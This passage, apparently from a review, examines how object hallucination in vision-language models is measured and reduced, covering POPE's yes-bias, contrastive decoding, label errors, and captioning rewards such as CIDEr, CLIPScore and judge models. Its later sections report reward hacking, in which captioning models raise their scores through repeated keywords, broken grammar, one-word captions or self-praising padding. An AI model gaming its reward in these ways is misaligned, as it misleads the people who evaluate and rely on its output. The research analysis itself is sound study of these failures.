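Yin and colleagues found that noise mostly made LLaVA-1.5 overlook real objects, although the disturbed runs were designed to make it invent objects. When asked how many uncut fruits were in one picture, the model answered four for the clean image, then three, two and none as the noise increased. On POPE's random COCO questions, it answered yes 39.2% of the time for clean images and 28.2% of the time for noisy ones.

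Subtracting the scores from a run that favours "no" pushes the result towards "yes". Suppose "yes" scores 0.5 below "no" for the clean image and 2 below for the noisy one. With α at 1, the combined difference is 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = +1, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes". This can happen whether or not the object is in the image.

The effect on accuracy then depends on the questions. The table gives the approximate number of correct and false yes-answers per 3,000 questions, calculated from the accuracy and share of yes-answers that Yin and colleagues published. It covers LLaVA-1.5 with greedy search, in which the model always writes the most probable next word.

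| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Share of yes-answers | Correct yes | False yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 1,144 | 32 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 1,275 | 117 |
| GQA, adversarial | None | 80.9% | 54.0% | 1,273 | 347 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 1,369 | 530 |

On the COCO questions, VCD improved accuracy by 1.5 points while more than tripling the number of times the model said an absent object was present. Those false yes-answers are the hallucinations that POPE is supposed to measure. Accuracy rose only because VCD also added 131 correct yes-answers. On GQA, false yes-answers grew by 183 and correct ones by 96, so accuracy fell.

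To test their explanation, Yin and colleagues built two controls that encourage yes-answers without giving the model any new information about the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. On the random COCO questions, the controls reached 87.6% and 89.6%, against 88.6% for VCD and 87.9% for SID. The second control produced about 1,257 correct yes-answers and 69 false ones, keeping nearly all of VCD's additional correct answers with far fewer errors. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already answered yes too often, both controls lowered accuracy, as VCD did.

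### A constraint that makes sampling almost greedy

Many papers on contrastive decoding test it with sampling, which picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampling works poorly for yes/no questions. When asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?", LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy search, which picks the most probable word, always gives the correct answer, "no", but sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven.

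Contrastive methods also include a plausibility constraint, which removes any word whose probability is less than a fraction β of the most likely word's. At the usual β of 0.1, the cut-off for this question is 9.1%, so "yes" is removed and sampling always picks the most likely word, as greedy search does. The constraint is meant to stop the subtraction from promoting absurd words, but it improves sampled answers even without subtraction.

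On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.6% with plain sampling, 85.4% with sampling and the constraint, and 87.8% with sampling and full VCD. Plain greedy search scored 87.1%, so most of VCD's 4.2-point gain over plain sampling was available without VCD. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all the gains of contrastive decoding to the constraint. This is true on GQA's popular questions, where the constraint supplied 1.3 of VCD's 1.4 points, but on the random COCO questions it supplied less than half, and the push towards yes probably explains much of the rest. The claim holds most clearly for ICD, whose accuracy with LLaVA-1.5 equalled that of the constraint alone, to the last published digit, on all six sets of COCO and A-OKVQA questions.

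F1 sometimes rose when accuracy did not. With sampling on A-OKVQA's adversarial questions, accuracy stayed at 74.8% under VCD, while the share of yes-answers rose from 55.9% to 62.8% and F1 rose from 76.2% to 77.6%.

### Further criticism and a partial defence

A follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026), supported the criticism. It replaced the correction for each question with a single constant added to the difference between the yes and no scores. On 9,000 COCO questions, the best constant brought LLaVA-1.5 to 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy search, and beat VCD, ICD and SID. Choosing the constant on the same questions inflates its score slightly, but tuning one number cannot raise the score much on so large a test.

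Bendre and colleagues also examined LLaVA-1.5's false yes-answers, where it answered yes about an absent object. VCD pushed 96.5% of these further towards yes, almost as strongly as it pushed the correct yes-answers. They conclude that the corrections have nothing to do with hallucination. This is too strong for SID, whose average push was about twice as large for correct yes-answers as for false ones. SID's correction therefore contains some information about the image, though it still pushed most false answers further towards yes.

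Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of contrastive decoding in *CONCOR*, but it is also only partial. They accept that POPE can reward a tendency to say yes, and find this pattern in VCD and SID. But AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image, raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects it accepted from 8.1% to 7.0%. A change in the tendency to say yes would have moved both shares in the same direction. SID still scored slightly higher than AvisC on POPE accuracy, at 84.7% against 84.5%.

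Chen and colleagues then built a test without yes/no questions. The model chooses from five objects, and in the main version only one is in the image. LLaVA-1.5 was right 71.1% of the time on its own, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. The criticism of VCD therefore holds, but some related methods may help a model tell present objects from absent ones. However, the answers were sampled, and part of the gain may come from the fact that any correction that widens the gap between the leading option and the others makes sampling more like greedy search.

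The criticism has not fully changed how researchers test new methods. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) appeared five months after the Mirage study and still reports POPE gains from sampling with a β of 0.1. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) does better by reporting a "yes-ratio gap" beside accuracy and F1. The gap exposes a method that only pushes the model towards answering yes, but a well-chosen constant could also balance the answers without improving perception.

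### Errors in the labels

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's annotations, so it inherits their mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images and agree on each answer.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Some wrong yes labels came from mistaking one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. Wrong no labels usually came from objects that are hard to see, such as people in the background. Some questions were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. A model that answered every clear question correctly would score at most 94.5% on the original labels, averaged over the three versions.

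Because most of the errors are in the yes labels, POPE gives models credit for saying yes to objects that are not there. Correcting the labels therefore changed the ranking of 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B, which said yes to 54% of the original questions, fell from first place to tenth by average F1. PaliGemma2-3B, which said yes to 41%, rose from fourteenth to fourth. On the random questions, false yes-answers almost doubled for most models because many answers POPE had counted as correct were hallucinations.

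The corrected test still does little to separate good models. Many of them recognise more than 90% of present objects and reject more than 90% of absent ones. *DASH* (2025) also describes POPE as saturated, because so many of the remaining false yes-answers are label errors.

### Whether POPE predicts caption accuracy

Li and colleagues checked whether the models' captions matched their yes/no answers. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 objects, and 5 of them appeared in its captions. The InstructBLIP result is weak evidence of agreement, because the model's captions elsewhere in the paper averaged about eight words, and a caption that short leaves out most objects regardless of how the model answers questions about them.

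The CLOSE experiments showed that models often answer no when asked about objects they have hallucinated in their own longer captions. A POPE question names an object, and the model only has to say whether it is in the image. When writing a caption, the model has to choose its own words and continue the text it has already written, so it can hallucinate objects even if it answers POPE questions correctly.

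CLOSE can improve captions without changing POPE scores. It acts only when the model names an object, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't do, so Wang and Lai found identical answers to both POPE and RePOPE with and without it. Yet it made captions more accurate at a moderate refusal rate.

By contrast, VCD with greedy search raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random COCO questions, but Yin and colleagues found that it also raised the CHAIRs of captions from 21.6% to 25.4%. Likewise, none of the contrastive methods that Bendre and colleagues tested on captions matched plain greedy search on CHAIR for any of three models. A model that becomes more likely to say yes may also become more likely to mention objects. This would fit the earlier results for LLaVA-NeXT, where VCD increased both object recall and hallucination.

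POPE scores can also improve far more than captions do, as happened with MiniGPT-4 after HA-DPO training. Before that training, the model's accuracy was 51%, about what a model gets by always giving the same answer, so much of the gain may have come from correcting that bias.

*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) compares the two kinds of test more systematically. Grounding objectives train a model to link words to regions of an image, for example by having it give the coordinates of a box around "the dog on the left". Earlier work had claimed, based mainly on yes/no questions, that these objectives reduce hallucination. The study trained four base models and twelve versions of them with grounding tasks added, then tested all sixteen on POPE and on short captions.

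The grounding tasks had little effect on either test. In the base model built on Llama 3, for example, learning to link phrases to regions raised accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions from 75.8% to 79.9% but lowered it on the random questions from 86.9% to 84.1%, which suggests that the model had mainly become more reluctant to say yes. CHAIRi barely moved, from 3.84% to 3.78%. A paper that reported only the adversarial result could have claimed a clear success.

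The published scores also allow a rough check of whether POPE predicts changes in captions. For six of the twelve grounded versions, the change in average accuracy on the COCO questions and the change in CHAIRi on COCO captions agreed on whether the model had improved. For the other six, they disagreed. Most of the changes were small enough to be noise, so POPE and caption accuracy may still be related, but a POPE gain of a point or so is weak evidence that captions have improved.

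Familiarity with COCO also inflates POPE scores. The grounding study used new questions about images from another collection, Objects365. The Llama 3 model's accuracy on adversarial questions fell from 75.8% on COCO images to 65.6% on Objects365 images with the same 80 categories, and to 58.2% with categories that COCO lacks.

Training on POPE's own format makes the score even harder to interpret. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on about 160,000 yes/no questions about COCO's 80 categories and treats the model's higher POPE accuracy as a sign of fewer hallucinations. Practice at answering such questions could also raise that accuracy. The paper has better evidence from a model trained only to connect phrases with image regions, which also improved on POPE. However, that improvement was still measured with yes/no questions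 rather than captions.

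## Training on text overlap and image-text similarity

CHAIR, SHR and POPE are designed to detect hallucination, but captioning models have a longer history of training on scores for general caption quality. Training on either of two such scores, CIDEr and CLIPScore, can raise the score while the captions get worse. Both ought to reward accuracy, because CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles human captions, CLIPScore measures how well it matches the image, and an accurate caption should do well on both.

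### How CIDEr training works

CIDEr breaks a caption into phrases of one to four words and gives rare phrases more weight, so "fire hydrant" counts for more than "of a". For each phrase length n, the weighted counts form a vector g_n. CIDEr averages the cosine similarity between the vectors of the caption c and those of the m human captions r_j for the same image:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4m}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\,g_n(r_j)\big)$$

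Published scores use a larger scale, on which good captioning models score above 100. The caption with the invented bench, which scored 0.87, would score 87 on that scale.

A captioning model first learns to reproduce human captions word by word, which is called cross-entropy training. Self-critical training then optimises CIDEr by reinforcement learning. The model writes one caption greedily and another by sampling or a wider search. Both captions get a CIDEr score R, and the update follows

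$$\big(R(\hat{c})-R(\hat{c}_{\text{greedy}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat{c}\mid I)$$

where P_θ is the probability that the model gives to the second caption ĉ for image I. If ĉ scores higher than the greedy caption, it becomes more probable. If it scores lower, it becomes less probable.

### CIDEr and hallucination in 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues compared models before and after this second stage on the standard COCO test set of 5,000 images.

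| Model | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |

CIDEr improved for every model, but hallucination clearly increased for TopDown and TopDown-BB. Longer captions alone can't explain this, because the share of mentions that were wrong also rose. LRCN's CHAIRs did not change, and FC's fell by one point, which could be chance. The three models whose CHAIRs rose all had an attention mechanism and had hallucinated less to begin with.

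Rohrbach and colleagues suggested that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly, and the arithmetic supports them. A wrong noun at the end of a ten-word caption spoils one of its ten single words, one of nine pairs, one of eight triples and one of seven four-word phrases. If people mention a bench in most park scenes, a model can raise its average score by naming one in every park caption.

The search for the final caption also affected hallucination. For models trained only with cross-entropy, keeping the five best partial captions at each step gave less hallucination than a narrower search. After CIDEr training, searching more thoroughly for Att2In's most probable caption led to more invented objects, with CHAIRs rising from 10.8% for the narrowest search to 12.2% for the five-way search.

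A different reward had the opposite effect. One group had trained a captioning model against a second network that tried to tell its captions from human ones. CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the model invented fewer objects, with CHAIRs falling from 10.7% to 8.2%. Human raters had found the captions comparable in quality to the original model's.

These results show that a quality score can rise by almost 10 points while the share of captions with an invented object rises by more than half. They come from small captioning models from 2018, so they do not establish how much a current chat model would hallucinate after CIDEr training.

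### SPICE and repeated facts

CIDEr training also damaged the language of captions. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (Elhagry and Kadaoui, 2021) explains how this can happen. CIDEr penalises captions that are too short and gives common phrases little weight, so a model can lengthen a caption with common words while barely lowering its score. One resulting caption was "a little girl holding a cat in a of a."

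SPICE, another overlap score, penalizes that ending. It turns captions into sets of facts about objects, attributes and relations, then compares the model's facts with those from human captions. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields a girl, a court, the girl's youth and her position on the court. The stray "in a of a" adds a relation that no human caption contains, which lowers the score.

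But SPICE accepts duplicate facts, as Elhagry and Kadaoui point out. A caption can repeat that the girl is on the court without lowering its score, so training on SPICE does not discourage repetition. Both scores also depend on what the human captions mention, so a true detail that all of them omit does not count.

### How CLIPScore works

CLIPScore needs no human captions. It uses CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, each of which outputs a vector. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Training pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. The score for an image I and a caption c is

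$$\text{CLIPScore}(I,c)=2.5\times\max\big(\cos(f_I(I),\,f_T(c)),\,0\big)$$

where f_I and f_T are the two encoders. The cosine rarely exceeds 0.4 in practice, and the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1.

CLIPScore is a reasonable measure of caption quality. In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared several scores with human ratings of captions for the Flickr8k photo collection. The rank correlation was 0.51 for CLIPScore and 0.44 for CIDEr, even though CIDEr compares each caption with human-written ones.

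### Why one similarity number misses small errors

During training, CLIP only has to match each image in a batch to its caption. The other captions usually describe something else, so the general topic is often enough to identify the right one. A caption about a woman on a phone is easy to tell apart from captions about trains and pizzas, even if it also mentions a bench that isn't in the image.

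Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose every caption has a topic t and is either correct or incorrect, which they write as c. Suppose also that the same share of captions is correct for every topic and image, so that b(c) is the same everywhere. A scorer that learns to tell an image's own captions from those of other images then has the optimum

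$$s(I,t,c)=\log\frac{p_I(t)\,b(c)}{p(t)\,b(c)}=\log\frac{p_I(t)}{p(t)}$$

up to a constant. Here p_I(t) is how often captions of this image have topic t, and p(t) is how often captions in general do. The term for correctness cancels because incorrect captions are just as common among the matching texts as among the others. Their derivation concerns an idealised reward model, but CLIP's training relies on the same kind of contrast.

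The same reasoning explains why counts and relations are difficult. "One bottle on a table" has nearly the same topic as "three bottles on a table", as does "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". Research on CLIP has repeatedly found that it treats text much like a bag of words, in which order matters little. Negation should be difficult too, because web captions seldom mention what is absent and "no dog" still contains the word "dog", though this is inferred rather than measured.

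Li, Fan and colleagues also measured how errors in long captions affect image-text similarity. They took 22,000 detailed captions, averaging 150 words, and made a corrupted copy of each. In most copies, they changed a word for a colour, number, size or position, for example turning a red fence blue. Other copies had shuffled sentences or the ending of another image's caption. The median cosine similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294, which corresponds to a fall in CLIPScore from 0.758 to 0.735.

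Part of the reason is that CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text. In 43% of the pairs, the edit came after that point and the score did not change. But only about a quarter of all edits lowered the score by .008 or more, so more than half of the edits within the limit also had little effect. A reward based on CLIPScore would not check anything after the first few sentences of a long caption.

CLIPScore is much better at catching a wrong object in a short caption. On the FOIL test, which swaps one noun in a human caption for another, Li, Peng and colleagues found that CLIPScore scored the true caption higher 88.7% of the time. CIDEr did so 85.7% of the time with one human reference caption and 94.3% with four.

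### Training on CLIPScore alone

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used CLIPScore as the reward in self-critical training. The aim was to produce more detailed captions than CIDEr training does, since human captions in COCO tend to name only the most prominent objects. Each model had 15 rounds of cross-entropy training, and all except the baseline then had 25 more rounds with one of four rewards. Retrieval in the table is the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first among the test images.

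| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore + grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIPScore alone raised image-text similarity sharply, but CIDEr collapsed. Extra detail can lower CIDEr harmlessly, because a caption with details that the human captions lack overlaps with them less, but this does not explain the whole drop. One caption for a photograph of an airport, for example, ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

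CLIP retrieved the right image from these captions 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for captions written by people. But the model had also trained on CLIP's scores, so the retrieval test largely repeats the measurement used in training. A test that ranks captions like these above human ones is a poor guide to which captions would help a reader.

A second test compared the captions with phrases that five people had written about each image's background, objects and relations. The model trained on CLIPScore alone included more of the words in these phrases than the CIDEr model did in all three categories, for example 20.8% against 13.1% for backgrounds. This test measures recall, so, like object recall on its own, it does not penalize false or meaningless extra words.

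### Adding a grammar reward

To repair the language, Cho and colleagues made ungrammatical captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human ones. They then retrained CLIP's text encoder together with a small classifier that outputs g(c), the probability that a caption is grammatical. The new reward was

$$R(I,c)=2\times\text{CLIPScore}(I,c)+g(c)$$

This removed most of the repetition and brought CIDEr back up to 71.0. It could not make captions more truthful, because g(c) depends only on the text and gives a fluent false caption the same grammar reward as a fluent true one. For the airport photograph, the new model wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The caption is readable and, unlike the CIDEr model's, mentions the rain, but it puts the aeroplanes on the terminal.

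Human raters preferred these captions to the CIDEr model's in 51.0% of comparisons and preferred the CIDEr model's in 30.8%; the rest were ties. Raters also compared captions on each kind of content. Against the model trained only with cross-entropy, the new captions won on attributes, 57.2% to 36.8%, but were nearly even on relations, 44.6% to 44.2%. The study covered only 50 images, and raters chose the better caption without marking false statements, so a caption with more detail and one more error could still win.

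### DiCO

In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (2024), Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues reproduced the collapse and proposed DiCO to prevent it. They also used PAC-Score, which has the same form as CLIPScore but uses a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions. The table shows their results for models with the largest of three visual encoders. A text classifier judged whether each caption was grammatical.

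| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | PAC-Score | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 126.6 | 0.758 | 0.831 | – |
| Self-critical, CLIPScore reward | 1.1 | 0.865 | 0.834 | 2.6% |
| Self-critical, PAC-Score reward | 51.1 | 0.805 | 0.862 | 72.6% |
| DiCO, CLIPScore reward | 82.6 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 95.4% |
| DiCO, PAC-Score reward | 89.1 | 0.812 | 0.877 | 94.3% |

Self-critical training on CLIPScore produced the highest CLIPScore in the table, but the captions were almost never grammatical. The CLIPScore gain of 0.107 equals about 0.043 in cosine similarity, nearly five times the 0.009 drop in median similarity between Li, Fan and colleagues' original and corrupted captions. Those captions were much longer, and one error probably matters more in a short caption, but the comparison suggests that a gain from repeated keywords could easily outweigh the penalty for a false detail.

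PAC-Score worked better as a reward, though one caption still began "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors in a garden". The reported figures also make it look better than it is, because Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues stopped each run when a version of the reward that includes human captions peaked. For PAC-Score, that was after the first round. Further training raised the reward but made the captions worse.

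DiCO replaces reinforcement learning with a variant of the DPO loss described earlier. The model writes five captions for an image. The one with the highest CLIPScore or PAC-Score becomes the winner y_w, and the other four become losers y_i. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{4}\gamma_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right)$$

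The weights γ_i add up to 1 and are larger for losers that score further below the winner. At the paper's setting, a loser gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.01 higher. As in ordinary DPO, β limits how far the model moves from the original, a limit that self-critical training lacks.

The restraint limits the damage but doesn't change what the reward measures. A smaller β raised the similarity scores and lowered CIDEr. Changing the number of losers had a similar effect. With one loser instead of four, DiCO reached a CIDEr of 109.5 and a PAC-Score of 0.861.

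Most tests of DiCO measure fluency, overlap with human captions, similarity and retrieval. The closest to a test of factual accuracy is a human comparison on 1,000 COCO images. Raters preferred DiCO's captions to those from self-critical training with PAC-Score in 59.4% of cases for correctness and 55.4% for helpfulness to someone who cannot see the image. But the correctness question covered both grammar and consistency with the image. Since the other model's captions were often ungrammatical, raters could have preferred DiCO's for their grammar alone.

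### Self-Cap

DiCO changes how the captioning model trains on a score. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-Cap, which instead retrains the scoring model on captions that had received undeservedly high scores.

1. Two captioning models train on versions of CLIPScore and PAC-Score that also use human captions. Their output is repetitive and ungrammatical.
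2. Each model writes a caption for every training image.
3. CLIP trains again on COCO. For each image, it must now pick the human caption over the two broken captions of the same image as well as the captions of other images.
4. The retrained CLIP serves as the reward for a new captioning model.

With a mid-sized visual encoder, the average number of repeated words per caption was 11.2 after training on CLIPScore and 5.1 after training on PAC-Score. With Self-Cap it was 2.6. The choice of broken captions mattered a great deal:

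| Broken captions in the reward model's training | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions with random damage | 41.2 | 0.812 |
| From the CLIPScore model | 57.3 | 0.808 |
| From the PAC-Score model | 78.9 | 0.803 |
| From both models | 81.4 | 0.800 |

Real examples of reward hacking were much more useful than artificially damaged captions. Each improvement in CIDEr came with a slightly lower CLIPScore, as one would expect if part of the earlier CLIPScore had come from broken language. But the reward model learns only from tricks that exploited the older scores, so a captioning model could find new ways to exploit the retrained score.

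The tests measure overlap, similarity, retrieval and repetition, so they support "fluent" in the paper's title better than "accurate". The two 2024 papers share several researchers and report the same results for self-critical training, so they count as one demonstration of the collapse, and Cho and colleagues' work is another.

Experiments by Li, Fan and colleagues give a reason to check Self-Cap for hallucination. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a vision-language model's captions of the same images, a contrast much like Self-Cap's. When the reward model chose among 16 new captions for each image, its choices had a CHAIRs of 41% to 43% across four tests. Random choices hallucinated less in every test, with a CHAIRs of 37% to 41%. The reward model had apparently learned to recognise a human style of writing. Self-Cap may not share this problem, because its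 broken captions differ from human ones in more obvious ways, but fluency scores could not reveal the problem if it did.

### Mixing similarity with CIDEr

A simpler remedy is to reward image-text similarity and text overlap together. Li, Peng and colleagues tried this with L-CLIPScore, which works like CLIPScore but uses a compressed CLIP that runs almost twice as fast.

| Reward | CIDEr | SPICE | L-CLIPScore |
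|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 114.5 | 19.9 | 76.3 |
| L-CLIPScore | 47.2 | 18.2 | 82.3 |
| Equal mix | 118.7 | 20.6 | 77.7 |

This team found the same collapse with a different captioning model. Training on L-CLIPScore alone produced strings of repeated visual words with few articles or prepositions. CIDEr fell by 59% but SPICE fell by only 9%, which fits SPICE's tolerance of duplicate facts.

The mixed reward, which used a version of L-CLIPScore that also compares captions with human ones, made the captions well-formed sentences again and slightly improved all three scores over CIDEr training. The gain in similarity was about a quarter of the gain from L-CLIPScore alone. Cho and colleagues' mixture of CIDEr and CLIPScore also kept the language intact and slightly improved similarity. However, in 2018, training on CIDEr often increased hallucination, and a CLIP-based score is a weak check on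 invented details.

These scores can't show whether an added detail is correct or hallucinated. For a photograph of a decorated doughnut, the model with the mixed reward wrote "a person holding a donut with a glass of wine". Li, Peng and colleagues present the wine as a detail that the human captions had missed. But an invented glass of wine would be missing from the human captions too, so someone has to look at the photograph to tell whether the wine is there.

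### Scoring each noun separately

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, argue that CLIP can detect many hallucinated objects if the score looks at them one at a time. Their fine-grained CLIPScore extracts the N nouns n_i from a caption s and averages their scores with that of the whole sentence:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

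In the OHD-Caps test, a scorer must pick the one caption without hallucinated objects from several for the same image. On COCO images, ordinary CLIPScore was right 22.6% of the time and the fine-grained version 62.2%. A version of CLIP trained specifically for this test was right 84.0% of the time.

CLIPScore did poorly here but reached 88.7% on FOIL. The two tests contain different errors. FOIL replaces a real object, so the false caption loses something that matched the image. Many OHD-Caps errors add an object and leave the true ones in place. Oh and Hwang noticed that ordinary CLIP tended to give higher scores to captions with such additions. In one example, the higher-scoring caption added a car and a chair to a street scene. Added objects are also the most common error in long captions by chat models.

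The fine-grained score would still have weaknesses as a reward. Suppose the caption of the woman on the phone scores 0.75 as a whole, "woman" scores 0.60, "phone" 0.65 and the invented "bench" 0.45. The average of the four scores is 0.61. If the sentence score stays the same, removing the bench raises the average to 0.67, but keeping the bench and mentioning the phone twice more also raises it, to 0.63. Only nouns get separate scores, so wrong counts, colours and relations affect only the sentence score.

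Oh and Hwang used this score to select training data for a vision-language model, not to train a captioning model. They then tested the vision-language model on POPE. Dropping the worst 30% of the data raised accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%, but a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. At the other four filtering levels, accuracy was between 50.1% and 51.8%, so the one better result may be luck.

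Success at spotting planted errors may not carry over to a model's own captions. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model on captions with small edits, which should teach it the differences that CLIP misses. It ranked captions above copies with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when it chose among 16 captions that a vision-language model had written for the same image, its choices had slightly higher CHAIRs than the model's greedy captions in all four tests, although ideal choices would have brought CHAIRs below 10%. Two real captions of one image differ in many ways at once, so a score that can detect a single changed detail, such as the color of a fence, may still not show which caption has fewer errors.

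## Judge models as rewards for captioning

A judge model that is given the image can check counts, colours and missing details as well as objects, so its score seems a better reward than one based on an object list or a similarity score. Since 2025, several teams have trained captioning models on such judges' scores. The captions then often changed in whatever way raised the score most easily, such as leaving things out or adding text that the judge did not penalise.

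### How one training step works

Most of these teams use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which follows the reinforcement learning step described earlier, usually with five to eight captions per image. The judge gives each caption j a score R_j, and the update depends on how far that score lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Some versions subtract the average without dividing by the spread.

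A judge that is equally harsh on every caption does no damage, because the harshness cancels out. But when the captions in a group are about equally accurate, even a slight bias can do a lot of damage if it is consistent, because the model mostly learns that bias. Suppose four captions are equally good, but the judge gives the shortest one 7 out of 10 and the others 6. The shortest then has an A of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same values that scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would give.

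### Two judges with opposite biases

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, with two judges. The first was UnifiedReward-2.0, a model built to score images and text. Its training data included many captions from text-to-image datasets, and such captions tend to be short and name only the main objects. Under this judge, Qwen's captions got steadily shorter until it wrote only ":description".

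The second judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself. With this judge, the captions became long and full of text that had little to do with the image, including repeated claims that the caption was high quality.

Xing and colleagues used a test called Prism, in which a text-only language model answers benchmark questions from the captions alone. Average accuracy was 39.9% with captions from the original model, 38.4% after training with UnifiedReward and 42.5% after training with the Qwen judge. Training with the Qwen judge therefore made the captions more informative, despite the padding. The UnifiedReward score is surprisingly close to the original for a model that ended up writing one word. The published examples from that run are still full paragraphs, so the test probably used a version from before the collapse.

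### Rewarding captions that answer questions

CapRL, the method Xing and colleagues propose, uses multiple-choice questions instead of a judge's opinion of the caption. A large vision-language model writes five questions about each training image. A smaller one then tries to answer each question several times, with and without the image. A question stays in the set only if the smaller model usually gets it right with the image and usually fails without it. This filtering left about 75,000 images.

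During training, a text-only language model receives the caption c and answers N questions q_k, drawn at random from those for the image. The reward is the share of correct answers a_k:

$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{LLM}(c,q_k)=a_k\big]$$

The program shuffles the options each time, because the answering model tends to favour certain positions.

This blocks both of the exploits above, because neither ":description" nor praise for the caption helps to answer a question about the image, such as what colour a frisbee is. Captions from the trained model scored 48.3% on Prism, as high as those from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. But Prism follows almost the same procedure as the reward, and its answering model was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The test therefore favours CapRL over the models trained with judges.

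The reward does not penalise a false claim unless it leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the questions about the photograph of the woman on the phone are what she is holding and what is behind her. A caption that mentions the phone and the car gets full marks even if it adds a bench, a dog and a chandelier that are not in the photograph.

Guessing can raise the reward even when a question covers the detail. If a question has four options and the caption omits the detail, the answering model has a 25% chance of being right. A captioning model that assigns only a 30% probability to the handbag being red therefore earns a higher reward, on average, by calling it red. If no question mentions the handbag, the guess doesn't lower the reward.

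### Coverage rises faster than accuracy

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measured accuracy and coverage separately. It reports that the training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7, but its factuality score only from 79.3 to 80.5. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split captions into single statements and had a vision-language model check each one. By this measure, CapRL's captions were slightly less accurate than the original model's (66.9 against 67.8) and scored lower on seven of nine image collections.

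Both changes are small, but they are changes in the share of statements that are correct. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) found that CapRL's captions were three times as long as the original model's. If the number of statements grew in proportion to length, CapRL's captions contain about three times as many false statements.

The pattern is clearer for video. On Dream-1K, a set of short clips, training Qwen3-VL-4B in this way raised recall from 33.4% to 45.4% and lowered precision from 89.4% to 82.3%. If correct claims grew in step with recall, unsupported claims rose to about two and a half times their original number. Yang and colleagues point out that long captions contain true details missing from the reference descriptions. These details probably explain some of the drop in precision, although the researchers had already made the references denser and told the judge to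 accept plausible extra details.

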